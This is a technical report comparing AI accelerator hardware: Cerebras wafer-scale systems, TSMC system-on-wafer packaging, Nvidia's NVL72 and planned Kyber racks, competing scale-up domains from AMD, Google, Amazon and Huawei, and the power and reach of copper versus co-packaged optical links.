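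*WaferLLM* (2025) reports an independent test on the older WSE-2. Its software reached up to 38.6 times the throughput of Nvidia's A100 running vLLM, a common inference program, but at most 1.7 times the energy efficiency. The wafer was much faster mainly because it used far more silicon and power.

Xie and colleagues expect about 2,000 tokens per second per user from the CS-3 on frontier models and nearly 4,000 from the CS-4, compared with a realistic 100 from Blackwell. The Kimi result suggests that these estimates are too high for the largest models. In May, SemiAnalysis itself expected less than 1,000 for models above a trillion parameters with million-token contexts. Speed per user is also a poor measure of total output, since a GPU serves many users at once at 100 tokens per second each.

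Cerebras advertises up to ten times the throughput per watt for the CS-4 compared with the CS-3, citing internal benchmarks and projections. Xie and colleagues expect the hardware to bring a slight improvement at best, because power rises almost as much as speed. The rest would presumably have to come from changes in how operators use the wafers, such as having other accelerators read the prompts. Cerebras already uses AMD GPUs for this in its own cloud, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026).

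Some customers will pay for speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that was meant to run 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI has committed to buying 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity between 2026 and 2028, with an option on another 1.25 gigawatts. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion and received warrants for its shares, so the contract reflects a financial interest in Cerebras as well as demand for its technology.

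Cerebras's deployment is behind schedule. In November 2026 the company said it lacked the capacity for a broad launch of Ultrafast, OpenAI's faster service for GPT-5.6 Sol. It blamed slow contracting and commissioning of data centres, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026). Cerebras has contracted 700 megawatts for delivery by the end of 2027, as Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026) reports. By 2025 it had built a 10-megawatt site in Oklahoma City. The site has 315 million cores, according to ServerNews' *315 млн ИИ-ядер и 1,4 квадрлн транзисторов*, which correspond to 350 wafers.

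### Tested dies on a wafer-sized carrier

TSMC's system-on-wafer technology builds a wafer-sized system from dies that are tested separately. In SoW-P, the manufacturer places the dies first and then builds the wiring that joins them. In SoW-X, it builds a wafer-sized interposer first and then adds the dies, as SemiWiki explains. SoW-X can include memory stacks and separate dies for input and output, which would remove the two main constraints on Cerebras's design. However, many parts must be attached successfully to each carrier. At the 99.8% success rate per part estimated earlier for large packages, only 82% of carriers with 100 parts would be usable, unless the manufacturer could repair them or work around failed parts.

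TSMC has postponed SoW-X. TSMC (2025) scheduled volume production for 2027 and promised 40 times the computing power of its packages at the time. In April 2026, TSMC gave 2029 as the expected date for a 40-reticle version. Its 14-reticle package is due in 2028, so customers will be able to buy about a third of the area without adopting a wafer-sized system.

TSMC introduced an early form of the technology in 2020, and Tesla was the first company to use it, in Dojo, a supercomputer for training driving software. Dojo was still the only adopter when TSMC presented a stacked successor in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to go 3D with wafer-sized processors*. That year, TSMC said Tesla's next Dojo training tile was in production, according to UCLA CHIPS's *Expect a Wave of Wafer-Scale Computers*. Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025. Elon Musk called the second generation "an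 evolutionary dead end" in a post quoted in BusinessGhana's *Elon Musk confirms shutdown of Tesla Dojo an evolutionary dead end*.

Musk said Tesla ended Dojo to avoid dividing its resources between two quite different chip designs, according to Transport Topics (2025). Tesla chose the line it also needed for its cars and planned to buy most of its other computing power from Nvidia and AMD. Dojo's end is therefore weak evidence about wafer-sized packaging, though it shows that a large customer did not find the benefits worth a separate design. Musk revived the name in January 2026 for a future chip intended for computing in space, according to TechSpot's *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown* (2026).

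### Why most vendors build packages and racks

Memory is probably the strongest reason. Other vendors can surround a die with HBM and pool the memory of many packages over fast links, whereas Cerebras must give up arithmetic area for every additional gigabyte of SRAM. This constraint matters more as models and contexts grow. In a sample of about 432,000 requests from coding tools, Xie and colleagues found a median input of 96,300 tokens, and Cerebras's public service is currently limited to 128,000.

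Software is another obstacle. A wafer has no shared memory and no central scheduler that can monitor every core, so a compiler has to plan much of the data movement in advance. *WaferLLM* compared its own software with two compilers adapted to the WSE-2. One treated the wafer as a single shared memory, and the other assumed that any two cores could communicate equally well. Both were orders of magnitude slower. GPU owners can use widely available software and switch machines between processing prompts and generating answers (decode) as demand changes. An operator who buys wafers for decode and other accelerators for prompts largely fixes the ratio between the two at purchase.

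Yield seems a weaker objection because Cerebras can use so many of its wafers, but the special masks, power converters and cooling parts are expensive. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one CS-3 and its supporting memory server cost $450,000.

A fault that Cerebras cannot route around in service disables the whole wafer, and a pipeline that depends on that wafer stops until the operator replaces it. The CS-4 makes replacement easier by putting each wafer in a removable module. Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Cerebras's shares fall, alleges that wafers fail after about two years. The claim has not been independently confirmed, but long-term failure rates would matter greatly to buyers.

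Per-chip figures mean little when the chip is a whole wafer. One WSE-3 has about 27 times the area and seven times the dense FP16 rate of a Blackwell package, but less than a sixth of the memory of one Blackwell Ultra. Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026) claims that the Turbo has 56 times the compute of a B300. That ratio implies 4.5 petaFLOP/s for the B300, about twice the B200's dense FP16 rate, so Cerebras appears to have compared its own rate with eightfold sparsity to Nvidia's rate with twofold sparsity. The Turbo's dense FP16 rate is about 14 times that of a B200.

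The same problem affects counts of chips in a data centre. OpenAI's 750 megawatts could power about 17,000 Turbo wafers if none of it went to cooling or other equipment. Together, the wafers would match the peak dense FP16 throughput of roughly 240,000 B200s, but they would have only 750 terabytes of memory, about as much as 2,600 Blackwell Ultra packages.

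## Racks that work as one scale-up domain

Most vendors keep their packages separate and connect them tightly enough that software can split a single layer of a model across dozens of them. Nvidia does this in its NVL72 racks. The GB200 NVL72 uses the original Blackwell package and the later GB300 NVL72 uses Blackwell Ultra, but both racks have the same layout.

### Inside the NVL72

*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes a GB300 rack with 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays. Each compute tray holds four GPUs and two of Nvidia's Grace CPUs, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Each switch tray holds two switch chips, for a total of 18. Each GPU has 18 NVLink ports, one connected to each switch chip, so data passes through exactly one switch chip between any two GPUs.

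Each of a Blackwell GPU's 18 links carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, or 100 in total. This gives one GPU 1.8 terabytes per second and 72 GPUs 130 terabytes per second. These totals count both directions, as vendors' figures usually do, so a GPU can receive at most 0.9 terabytes per second.

All these links are copper. Each pair of wires carries 200 gigabits per second, so a link needs two pairs in each direction, and the rack's 1,296 links need 5,184 pairs in total. In the Rubin version of the rack, NVIDIA packs the cables into up to four ready-made cartridges at the back, and the trays plug into them.

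Nvidia's first eight-GPU server, the DGX-1, connected some pairs of GPUs directly rather than through switches, and the remaining pairs had to use PCIe, a slower general-purpose connection. A full mesh, with a direct link between every pair, takes 28 links for eight GPUs but 2,556 for 72, and each of the 72 GPUs would need 71 ports. A mesh also splits each GPU's bandwidth among fixed links, so a GPU in an eight-GPU mesh can send only a seventh of its bandwidth directly to any one neighbour, even when its other six links are idle. With switches, a GPU in the NVL72 can use all its bandwidth to send to one other GPU or divide it among all 71, but GPUs sending to the same one must share its incoming bandwidth.

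The DGX A100 server already had a switched design, with eight GPUs and six switch chips. Its total bandwidth was 4.8 terabytes per second. The NVL72 has 27 times as much, because it has nine times as many GPUs and each has three times the bandwidth.

### Reading another GPU's memory

Suppose a program on GPU A needs a value from the memory of GPU B, in a different tray. *Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods* (Fatima, Ta and Beckmann, 2026) describes the path this request takes over UALink, an open alternative to NVLink. NVLink also translates addresses at the receiving end, so its main steps should be similar.

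1. A processing unit on GPU A issues an ordinary load instruction with a virtual address, the kind of address that programs use. GPU A finds no copy of the data in its caches.
2. GPU A's memory management unit looks up the address. GPU B belongs to a tray with its own operating system, so the lookup gives a network address, which only GPU B can convert into a location in its memory.
3. The request crosses GPU A's internal wiring to one of the links, passes through a switch chip and arrives at GPU B.
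4. A separate memory management unit on GPU B converts the network address into a physical one.
5. GPU B reads the value from its HBM and sends it back through a switch.

In their simulation, Fatima and colleagues assume delays of 120 nanoseconds for a GPU's internal wiring, 300 for a link, 300 for a switch and 150 for the memory. With these delays, GPU A needs roughly one to two microseconds to read from GPU B's memory, compared with about 0.3 microseconds to read from its own. Communication software often avoids this round trip by having GPU B write the data to GPU A as soon as it is ready.

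NVIDIA describes the Rubin version of the rack as "one giant GPU". That is a fair description of how its memory is addressed. A program can read and write the memory of any GPU in the rack without involving a CPU or a network adapter, and each GPU is equally far from all the others. A model can therefore use the rack's 20 terabytes of HBM as one pool.

In other respects the rack is still 72 separate GPUs. A Blackwell GPU reads its own memory at about 8 terabytes per second and other GPUs' memory at no more than 0.9. Each GPU runs its own sequence of programs, usually under its own CPU process. Within a single GPU, a hardware scheduler assigns work to whichever processing units are free, but no hardware spreads one program over the whole rack. A developer or a software library has to divide the model, place the parts and schedule the exchanges between them.

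### Other ways to connect a domain

The bandwidths in this table count both directions. Those for Helios, Trainium3 and TPU7x follow the vendors' announcements.

| System | Accelerators | Bandwidth per accelerator (TB/s) | Topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX A100 | 8 | 0.6 | one tier of switches |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 1.8 | one tier of switches |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 3.6 | one tier of switches |
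| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer | up to 144 | about 2.5 | switches |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | about 0.8 | two tiers of switches |
| Google TPU7x pod | up to 9,216 | 1.2 | three-dimensional torus |

AMD connected the eight GPUs of its MI300X servers in a full mesh. Helios, its first rack-scale system, connects 72 MI455X packages through switches, much as Nvidia does. Amazon also moved to switches in its Trainium3 UltraServer, after connecting the 64 chips of the Trainium2 version in a torus. Mixture-of-experts models are a likely reason, because they may require any chip to send tokens to any other.

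In a torus, each chip has links only to its neighbours, and the rows wrap around so that the last chip connects to the first. Each chip in Google's three-dimensional version has six links and forwards traffic for others. This keeps down the cost of a large domain, because the number of links grows only in proportion to the number of chips. The drawback is that data may have to cross many links to reach its destination, up to 32 if the 9,216 chips form a block of 16 by 24 by 24.

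Bandwidth across the middle of the pod is also scarce. Cutting the pod into equal halves severs 768 links. If each chip divides its bandwidth equally among its six links, those links carry about 154 terabytes per second, or 33 gigabytes per second for each chip in one half. The same cut through an NVL72 leaves every GPU its full 1.8 terabytes per second. A TPU pod can therefore use its bandwidth well when chips mostly pass data to their neighbours, as in many training collectives, but not when every chip sends to every other. Because of this limit, the pod's 9,216 chips are not directly comparable with the NVL72's 72 GPUs.

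Google joins blocks of 64 chips through optical circuit switches, which use mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another without reading the data. An operator can use the switches to connect the blocks in different shapes for different jobs.

Huawei uses switches at a much larger scale than Nvidia. The CloudMatrix 384 has 384 Ascend 910C packages in 12 compute racks, plus four racks of network equipment. Its fabric is entirely optical, and the system contains 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per accelerator. Xu and colleagues class it as a two-tier design, in which accelerators connect to a lower tier of "leaf" switches and an upper tier of "spine" switches connects the leaves. Data may have to pass through three switches instead of one and can meet congestion between the tiers.

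Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 makes up for a weaker accelerator, the 910C, with a larger scale-up domain. Xu and colleagues list the 910C at about 0.78 petaFLOP/s in dense bfloat16, roughly a third of a B200's rate. The full CloudMatrix 384 reaches about 300 petaFLOP/s, compared with about 160 for 72 B200s, and has around 49 terabytes of HBM. In September 2025, Huawei announced plans for much larger successors, the Atlas 950 with 8,192 accelerators in late 2026 and the Atlas 960 with 15,488 in late 2027.

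A single tier of switches can also connect well over 72 accelerators. The UALink standard allows up to 1,024 and rules out links between switches. In practice, the number of ports on a switch chip sets the limit. Each switch chip in the NVL72 uses 72 ports, so a 144-GPU rack with the same wiring plan needs switch chips with 144 ports.

### Waiting for the slowest GPU

A collective cannot finish until every GPU has contributed its data, so GPUs that arrive early wait. Designers usually assume that all GPUs arrive together. Devraj, Bowen and Singh tested this assumption in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) by fine-tuning four language models on groups of four or eight A100, H100 and H200 GPUs and recording about 293,000 collectives.

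Each GPU's log used its own clock, so the researchers could not compare arrival times directly. Instead, they compared how long the collective lasted on each GPU. All GPUs leave a collective at almost the same moment, so if it lasted longer on one GPU than on another, the first must have arrived earlier by the difference.

The GPUs reached the same collective hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart, even when they had identical work. In an eight-GPU domain, waiting could take up nearly 40% of the communication time in tensor parallelism. Devraj and colleagues traced the operations that led up to each late arrival and attributed 78% of the delay to matrix multiplications that ran longer on some GPUs than on others. The slowest GPU kept changing, so replacing any single GPU would not solve the problem. The delays arise partly because each GPU adjusts its own clock speed. Fixing all the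 clocks at the same speed shortened the waits but slowed training by up to 14%.

The wait depends on the slowest of n GPUs, and the largest of many random values tends to rise as their number grows. The researchers model the average wait τ as

τ(n) = b × (μ + σ × (γ + ln(n/m)))

Here b is the typical spread in the running time of a block of computation, μ and σ are constants fitted to groups of m = 4 GPUs, and γ is about 0.577. Every doubling of the domain adds the same amount of waiting, so going from 72 GPUs to 576 adds that amount three times. A version of the formula fitted to a run on four GPUs predicted the variation across 128 quite well, although those 128 were in 32 separate servers.

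Devraj and colleagues had no 72-GPU rack, so they simulated one from their measurements of Llama 3 70B on H200s. To keep communication below 12% of training step time, the simulated rack needed 3.3 times as much bandwidth per GPU as it would need in a simulation that ignored waiting. Doubling each GPU's bandwidth from 3.6 to 7.2 terabytes per second reduced communication time, but growing the domain from 72 to 144 GPUs increased it by the same amount. Faster links bring diminishing returns because they shorten only the transfer itself.

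The factor of 3.3 depends heavily on the limit of 12%. In a related simulation that also varied the size of the domain, waiting raised the switch capacity needed by a factor of 1.6 with a limit of 20% and by a factor of 10 with a limit of 11%. Below some limit, no amount of bandwidth is enough. The simulations also favoured smaller domains, such as 56 GPUs instead of 96 with the fastest switches, but several other sizes came within 10% of the best result. They are therefore weaker evidence against large domains than against expecting gains in proportion to bandwidth. A model that needs the memory of 72 GPUs will still run better in one domain than in two.

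The study covers only training. In decode, each computation is much shorter, so the differences between GPUs should be smaller in absolute terms, but there is also less time to spare. In an example from Xu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, would need about 252 collectives per token. If each token may take 10 to 25 milliseconds and communication may take a tenth of that, each collective has only 4 to 10 microseconds, and a wait of even a few microseconds would use up much of it.

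### The cost of translating addresses

Translating network addresses on the receiving GPU also takes time. The GPU keeps recent translations in small caches called TLBs. If a translation is not cached, the GPU has to look it up in a table in memory, which can take five successive reads.

Fatima and colleagues simulated the delay from address translation in domains of 8 to 64 GPUs connected by UALink switches. Each GPU sent different data to every other GPU, as in expert parallelism, in exchanges of 1 megabyte to 4 gigabytes. They compared the results with an ideal system that translates addresses instantly. Exchanges of 1 megabyte took up to 1.4 times as long as in the ideal system, and those of 16 megabytes about 1.1 times. With 16 GPUs and 1 megabyte, translation accounted for up to 30% of the round-trip time.

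Small exchanges are slowed most because they finish before the caches fill. A large exchange needs the same first lookups but spreads the delay over many more requests. The number of translations a GPU needs at once grows with the number of GPUs it exchanges data with, so larger domains need larger caches, but capacity beyond what those translations require brings little benefit. Fatima and colleagues suggest loading the translations in advance, while the GPUs are still computing.

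These results are less certain than the measurements of waiting time. The UALink specification gives few details about the translation hardware, so the researchers borrowed its structure and sizes from earlier GPU designs. They also started with empty caches, whereas a server that generates tokens continuously would probably reuse the same memory areas and find most translations already in the cache. This problem looks easier to fix than waiting for the slowest GPU, because vendors can probably solve most of it through software and modest hardware changes.

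### Failures and spare GPUs

If one GPU fails during a collective operation, the others wait for data that never arrives. The software then has to stop the job, remove the failed GPU and restart. Training jobs usually restart from the last saved copy of the model. A larger domain has more GPUs whose failure can interrupt a job.

Suppose each GPU works 99.9% of the time (down about nine hours a year) and failures are independent. The probability that all n GPUs work at the same time is then 0.999ⁿ. The last column gives the number of spare GPUs the domain would need for a job to have enough working GPUs at least 99.9% of the time.

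| GPUs in the domain | All working | Spares needed |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 93% | 2 |
| 144 | 87% | 2 |
| 576 | 56% | 4 |
| 1,152 | 32% | 6 |

A job that needs every GPU in a 72-GPU domain would be down for about 25 days a year. With 576 GPUs, it would be down for about 160. Keeping a few GPUs as spares almost eliminates this downtime, and the share of GPUs needed as spares falls from 2.8% in a 72-GPU domain to 0.5% in a 1,152-GPU domain.

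In practice, the four GPUs in a compute tray can fail together because they share CPUs and other parts, and a technician who removes the tray to repair one GPU takes all four out of service. If the GPUs in each tray always failed together, but each tray still worked 99.9% of the time, all 18 trays in an NVL72 would be working at once 98% of the time, and one spare tray would be enough. An operator might still keep two trays free, because this leaves 64 GPUs, and the dimensions of most models divide more evenly by 64 than by 68 or 72. This sets aside 11% of the rack's GPUs, but they can run small jobs until the main job needs them.

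A spare has to be in the same domain as the GPU it replaces, because a spare in the next NVL72 could communicate with the rest of the job only over the slower scale-out network. Google's optical circuit switches ease this constraint by letting an operator swap a block of 64 TPUs for another anywhere in the pod. If each chip again works 99.9% of the time, all 9,216 chips would work at once only about 0.01% of the time, but on average 135 of the 144 blocks would have no failed chip. Google could therefore build a nearly full-size torus most of the time without immediate repairs.

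Switch failures are less serious in principle. An NVL72 GPU that loses its link to one switch chip keeps 17 of its 18 links, or 94% of its bandwidth. If an entire switch tray fails, it keeps 89%. Whether a job survives depends on how well the software redirects the traffic.

### Nvidia's plans for 144, 576 and 1,152 GPUs

Nvidia calls its current rack design Oberon and the planned successor Kyber. At its GTC conference in March 2026, the company presented three domain sizes for Rubin Ultra and a fourth for Feynman, according to The Decoder.

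| Name | Packages | Cabinets | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | 72 | 1 Oberon | Rubin Ultra |
| NVL144 | 144 | 1 Kyber | Rubin Ultra |
| NVL576 | 576 | 8 of 72 packages each | Rubin Ultra |
| NVL1152 | 1,152 | 8 Kyber | Feynman |

The systems with eight cabinets need optical links between them, and Xu and colleagues list NVL576 with two layers of switches.

Two of these numbers also have other meanings. In 2025 Nvidia used the name NVL576 for a single Kyber rack, because its 144 packages were to have four dies each, as Heise's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains. Nvidia also sells the Vera Rubin POD, a group of 40 racks with 1,152 GPUs. The GPUs are in 16 separate NVL72 racks connected by Ethernet or InfiniBand, so they don't form a single scale-up domain, although Devraj and colleagues cite the POD as an example of a 1,152-GPU domain.

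Kyber mounts its compute trays vertically, like books on a shelf. Each tray holds four GPUs and two CPUs. The main novelty is the midplane, a rigid circuit board between the compute trays at the front and the switches at the back. It replaces the cable cartridges and carries every link between GPUs. Tom's Hardware cites trade analyses that describe a board of nearly a square metre with 78 layers, made by laminating three 26-layer sections. Its wires are at most 25 micrometres apart, and their impedance must stay within 5% of its target to keep the signals from degrading too much. Wiring the same rack with cables would take more than 20,000 of them.

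On 5 July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than a year, to 2028. In a post quoted in The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, the firm wrote that the midplane "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint". It also reported that Nvidia had cancelled NVL72x2, a stopgap that would have placed two Oberon racks back to back. Cloud companies objected to its unusual shape and the extra work of running it, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*. SemiAnalysis expected NVL576 to ship late or only in small numbers, because the optical switches would not be ready for full production before Feynman.

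Nvidia denied the delay, according to Li (2026) in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*. The company said its roadmap was intact, but Tom's Hardware pointed out that it did not specify whether it meant the roadmap shown in March or a later revision. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* (Tu, 2026) reports that suppliers in Taiwan expected little effect on Nvidia's chip roadmap or market position, though this does not establish whether the rack will be on time.

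The report of a delay comes from one firm, SemiAnalysis, and the many articles about it don't independently confirm it. However, SemiAnalysis named a specific part and a plausible reason, while Nvidia denied the delay without giving a shipping date. A board with 78 layers and such narrow tolerances would be hard to produce in volume, so some delay seems more likely than not. Nvidia had in any case planned to use Kyber for Feynman in 2028, in one version with copper links and another with optical ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs*. A delay to 2028 would mean that few or no Rubin Ultra packages went into Kyber racks.

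Later announcements have not settled the question. Nvidia began shipping the Vera Rubin NVL72, which uses the Oberon cabinet, during 2026. At the end of November it presented Kyber Galaxy, a smaller and lighter version of the Vera Rubin NVL72 for data centres in orbit, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts space supercomputer amid scrutiny of Jensen Huang* (2026) reports. Kyber Galaxy is related to the 144-GPU rack only by name.

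If SemiAnalysis is right about both the rack and the two-die version of Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's largest domain in volume production in 2027 will still have 72 packages and 144 dies, the same as the GB200 NVL72. Any gain over today's racks would have to come from faster dies, memory and links. AMD's Helios would have the same number of packages, and Google and Huawei would still offer much larger domains with less bandwidth per accelerator.

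## Co-packaged optics and the reach of copper

The NVL72 occupies a single rack largely because its copper cables have a short reach. At 200 gigabits per second, a passive cable, with no electronics in it, reaches only about a metre. Optical fibre reaches much further, but converting every bit into light and back takes power and adds parts that can fail.

### Why faster signals have a shorter reach

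Engineers measure the loss along a cable in decibels. A loss of 10 decibels leaves a tenth of the signal's power, and a loss of 20 leaves a hundredth. The loss in decibels is proportional to the cable's length and also grows with the signal's frequency. High-frequency current crowds into the surface of the wire, which raises the resistance with the square root of the frequency. The insulation also absorbs energy, roughly in proportion to the frequency. Doubling the frequency therefore multiplies the decibels lost per metre by 1.4 to 2.

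Copper's reach depends on how weak a signal the receiver can still read. In *The 1.2-Meter Challenge*, Blackburn, who works for the connectivity company Astera Labs, puts the limit for current-generation links at 40 decibels of loss, which leaves a ten-thousandth of the original power. The cables in a modern AI rack can be 1.75 metres long, a distance Blackburn considers hard to cover within that limit.

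The table lists the longest passive cable for each data rate per lane. A lane is one stream of bits, carried by one pair of wires in each direction.

| Data rate per lane | Reach of a passive copper cable |
|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | 5 m |
| 50 Gbit/s | 3 m |
| 200 Gbit/s | about 1 m |
| 400 Gbit/s | tens of centimetres (expected) |

The first two rows come from product sheets, NVIDIA's *MCP1600-C0xxEyyz 100GbE QSFP28 DAC Cable Product Specifications* and Optcore's *200G QSFP56 Passive Direct Attach Copper Cable*. According to Keysight's *Validation of Achieving 200 Gb/s Signaling per Electrical Lane*, the IEEE, which sets the Ethernet standards, aimed for a reach of at least 1 metre at 200 gigabits. In *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*, Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025) give about the same reach in practice and expect tens of centimetres after the next doubling.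 Between 25 and 200 gigabits, the reach fell by a factor of about 1.7 with each doubling. On that trend, a passive cable at 100 gigabits would reach a little under 2 metres.

Designers went from 25 to 50 gigabits per second at roughly the same frequency by using four voltage levels instead of two, so that each pulse carries two bits. The levels are then only a third as far apart, so the receiver needs a cleaner signal to distinguish them.

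Vendors can extend the reach of copper a little. The trade magazine Design World describes 3- and 5-metre cables for lanes of this speed, with built-in chips that restore the signal. These chips use power, but the extra length is enough to reach a neighbouring rack. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) lists a 288-GPU version of Rubin Ultra that would join two Kyber racks with copper. Slower lanes would also reach further, but halving the speed in an NVL72 would double the number of wire pairs from 5,184 to 10,368.

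A row of eight racks is nearly 5 metres long, and the cables connecting them also run up and down inside the racks. Domains of that size need optics for at least some connections. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Google's TPU pods already use optical links.

### The path of a bit

Most optical links in data centres use pluggable modules, small boxes that plug into the front of a switch. Data leaves the switch chip through a SerDes, a circuit that converts data into a fast serial signal and back. The signal then crosses the chip's package, several inches of circuit board and a connector to reach the module. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the loss on this path at up to 22 decibels for a 200-gigabit channel, which leaves less than 1% of the signal's power.

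A digital signal processor (DSP) in the module repairs the distorted signal. The signal then drives a modulator, which imprints the data on a laser beam. At the other end of the fibre, a detector turns the light back into current, and a second DSP repairs the signal. The signal then crosses another connector and board to the receiving chip.

Co-packaged optics puts the optical engine, which converts between electrical and optical signals, inside the switch chip's package. This shortens the electrical path to millimetres and reduces the loss to about 4 decibels, which leaves about 40% of the signal's power. It also removes the connector, the long stretch of board and the module's DSP, which is no longer needed to repair the signal. The chip still has a SerDes, but it can be simpler and have a shorter range. Nvidia keeps the lasers outside the package in removable units, and fibres carry their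 light to the engines.

Two other designs fall between these. A linear pluggable module has no DSP but keeps the plug and the long electrical path, so the SerDes on the chip has to compensate for the distortion. Near-package optics places the engine next to the package, which keeps the electrical path short and makes it less likely that the operator will have to replace the chip if the engine fails.

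### Energy per bit

Bernadskiy and colleagues compare the energy these links need, including the SerDes on the chips. The last column applies their figures to an NVL72. Its 72 GPUs can each send 0.9 terabytes per second, or 518 terabits per second in total, so every 10 picojoules per bit adds about 5 kilowatts. Each bit crosses two links, one to a switch chip and one from it, which doubles the power.

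| Type of link | Converter and laser (pJ/bit) | With SerDes (pJ/bit) | All NVL72 links (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive copper | none | about 5 | 5 |
| Co-packaged optics | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Linear pluggable | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Pluggable with DSP | 16 | 21 | 22 |

Nvidia said in 2024 that pluggable modules would have needed 20 kilowatts just to drive the rack's NVLink connections, according to Bernadskiy and colleagues. That would have been a sixth of the rack's 120-kilowatt budget. In the table, the modules alone account for about 17 of the 22 kilowatts, so Nvidia's claim looks realistic.

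Huawei accepted this power use in the CloudMatrix 384. If each of its 6,912 optical modules runs at 400 gigabits per second and uses 16 picojoules per bit, the modules draw about 44 kilowatts, or 115 watts per accelerator. That would be about 7% of the system's total power if it used as much per accelerator as an NVL72.

The energy used per bit will matter more as bandwidth grows. In *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave*, Chen (2026) expects the bandwidth of an Nvidia rack to rise from about 130 terabytes per second with Blackwell to more than 1,000 with Feynman. At that bandwidth, links as efficient as today's copper would draw about 40 kilowatts, and pluggable modules would draw about 170.

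In these figures, co-packaged optics is hardly better than a linear pluggable module, mainly because Bernadskiy and colleagues assume the same long-range SerDes for both, at 5 picojoules per bit. With a short-range SerDes, which they put at 1 to 2 picojoules per bit, co-packaged optics would need 8 or 9 picojoules per bit. They work for Lightmatter, which has an obvious interest in the comparison because it sells a competing design that stacks the processor on top of the optical layer. They estimate that this design uses roughly 3 to 4 picojoules per bit, less than copper.

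### Lambda's co-packaged network

Co-packaged optics is already in use in the scale-out network. In November 2026 the cloud company Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec with Nvidia's co-packaged InfiniBand switches. According to Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*, each switch has 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second and 18 removable light sources. The links inside each NVL72 rack are still copper.

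Lambda says one of these switches uses 3.95 kilowatts, compared with about 7.0 for a standard one, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda*. The saving is 21 watts per port. Nvidia's figures of 30 watts for a pluggable interface and 9 for a co-packaged one give the same difference, so Lambda probably calculated its saving from Nvidia's specifications instead of measuring it.

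The match also suggests that by "interface" Nvidia means one 800-gigabit port. A pluggable module would then use about 37 picojoules per bit, more than twice the figure from Bernadskiy and colleagues. With their figures for both kinds of optics, the saving would be about 1 kilowatt per switch instead of 3. Nvidia may have used modules with unusually high power consumption in its comparison, so it seems safer to treat 3 kilowatts as an upper estimate.

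Lambda calculates that a cluster of 10,368 GPUs needs 216 of the switches and saves 658 kilowatts, enough to run 470 more GPUs at 1.4 kilowatts each. A rack of 72 GPUs that draws 120 kilowatts uses about 1.7 kilowatts per GPU, and at that rate the saved power would run about 395 more GPUs, or 4% of the cluster. Larger clusters save more power per GPU because they need more layers of switches. For 41,472 GPUs, Lambda counts 1,440 switches, or one for every 29 GPUs, compared with one for every 48 in the smaller cluster.

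Lambda also compared the two kinds of optics in operation and found identical throughput, as expected from ports of the same speed. With co-packaged optics, delays were 3.8% shorter within a rack-sized group and 10.1% shorter across a pod, the largest group it tested. The larger gain across a pod makes sense because messages there pass through more switches and so avoid more DSPs. The co-packaged optics ran at a median of 36°C, compared with 51°C for pluggable modules.

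The evidence on reliability is weaker. Nvidia claims up to 15 times higher reliability, but the announcement gives no failure counts. EconoTimes' *Lambda cuts network delays in AI cluster tests, Nvidia says* (2026) points out that Nvidia's post about the tests gave neither their dates nor their duration. ServerNews' *Lambda развернула CPO-коммутаторы NVIDIA Quantum-X* reports that the new switches need only a quarter as many lasers. If each laser failed as often as before, laser failures would fall to a quarter. The rest of the claimed improvement would have to come from cooler lasers and the removal of DSPs and connectors.

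Even a severalfold improvement would matter to operators. Converge Digest reports Lambda's estimate that a network for 128,000 GPUs would need about 655,000 pluggable modules. If one in 200 failed each year, technicians would have to replace about nine a day.

### Plans for optical scale-up links

Optical links in the scale-up domain are at an earlier stage outside Huawei's and Google's systems. The table lists the main plans as of December 2026.

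| Developer | Design | Planned date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | NVL576, co-packaged optics between racks | with Rubin Ultra, from 2027 | announced, small numbers expected |
| Nvidia | NVL1152, co-packaged optics at least between racks | 2028 | announced |
| Nvidia | optical engines on the interposer | after 2028 | prototype |
| Lightmatter | near-package optics | 2027, in volume 2028 | running in laboratory racks |
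| Lightmatter | co-packaged optics | samples 2027, in volume from late 2028 | running in laboratory racks |
| Ayar Labs and MediaTek | engines for both designs | none given | design sent to the factory |

Nvidia uses copper wherever it still works. Patel and colleagues expect every Rubin and Rubin Ultra rack to use copper internally, with optics only on the switches that connect the racks of an NVL576. They think Nvidia will build the NVL576 mainly for testing. The Decoder reports that Nvidia already has a working prototype called Polyphe, based on the older GB200.

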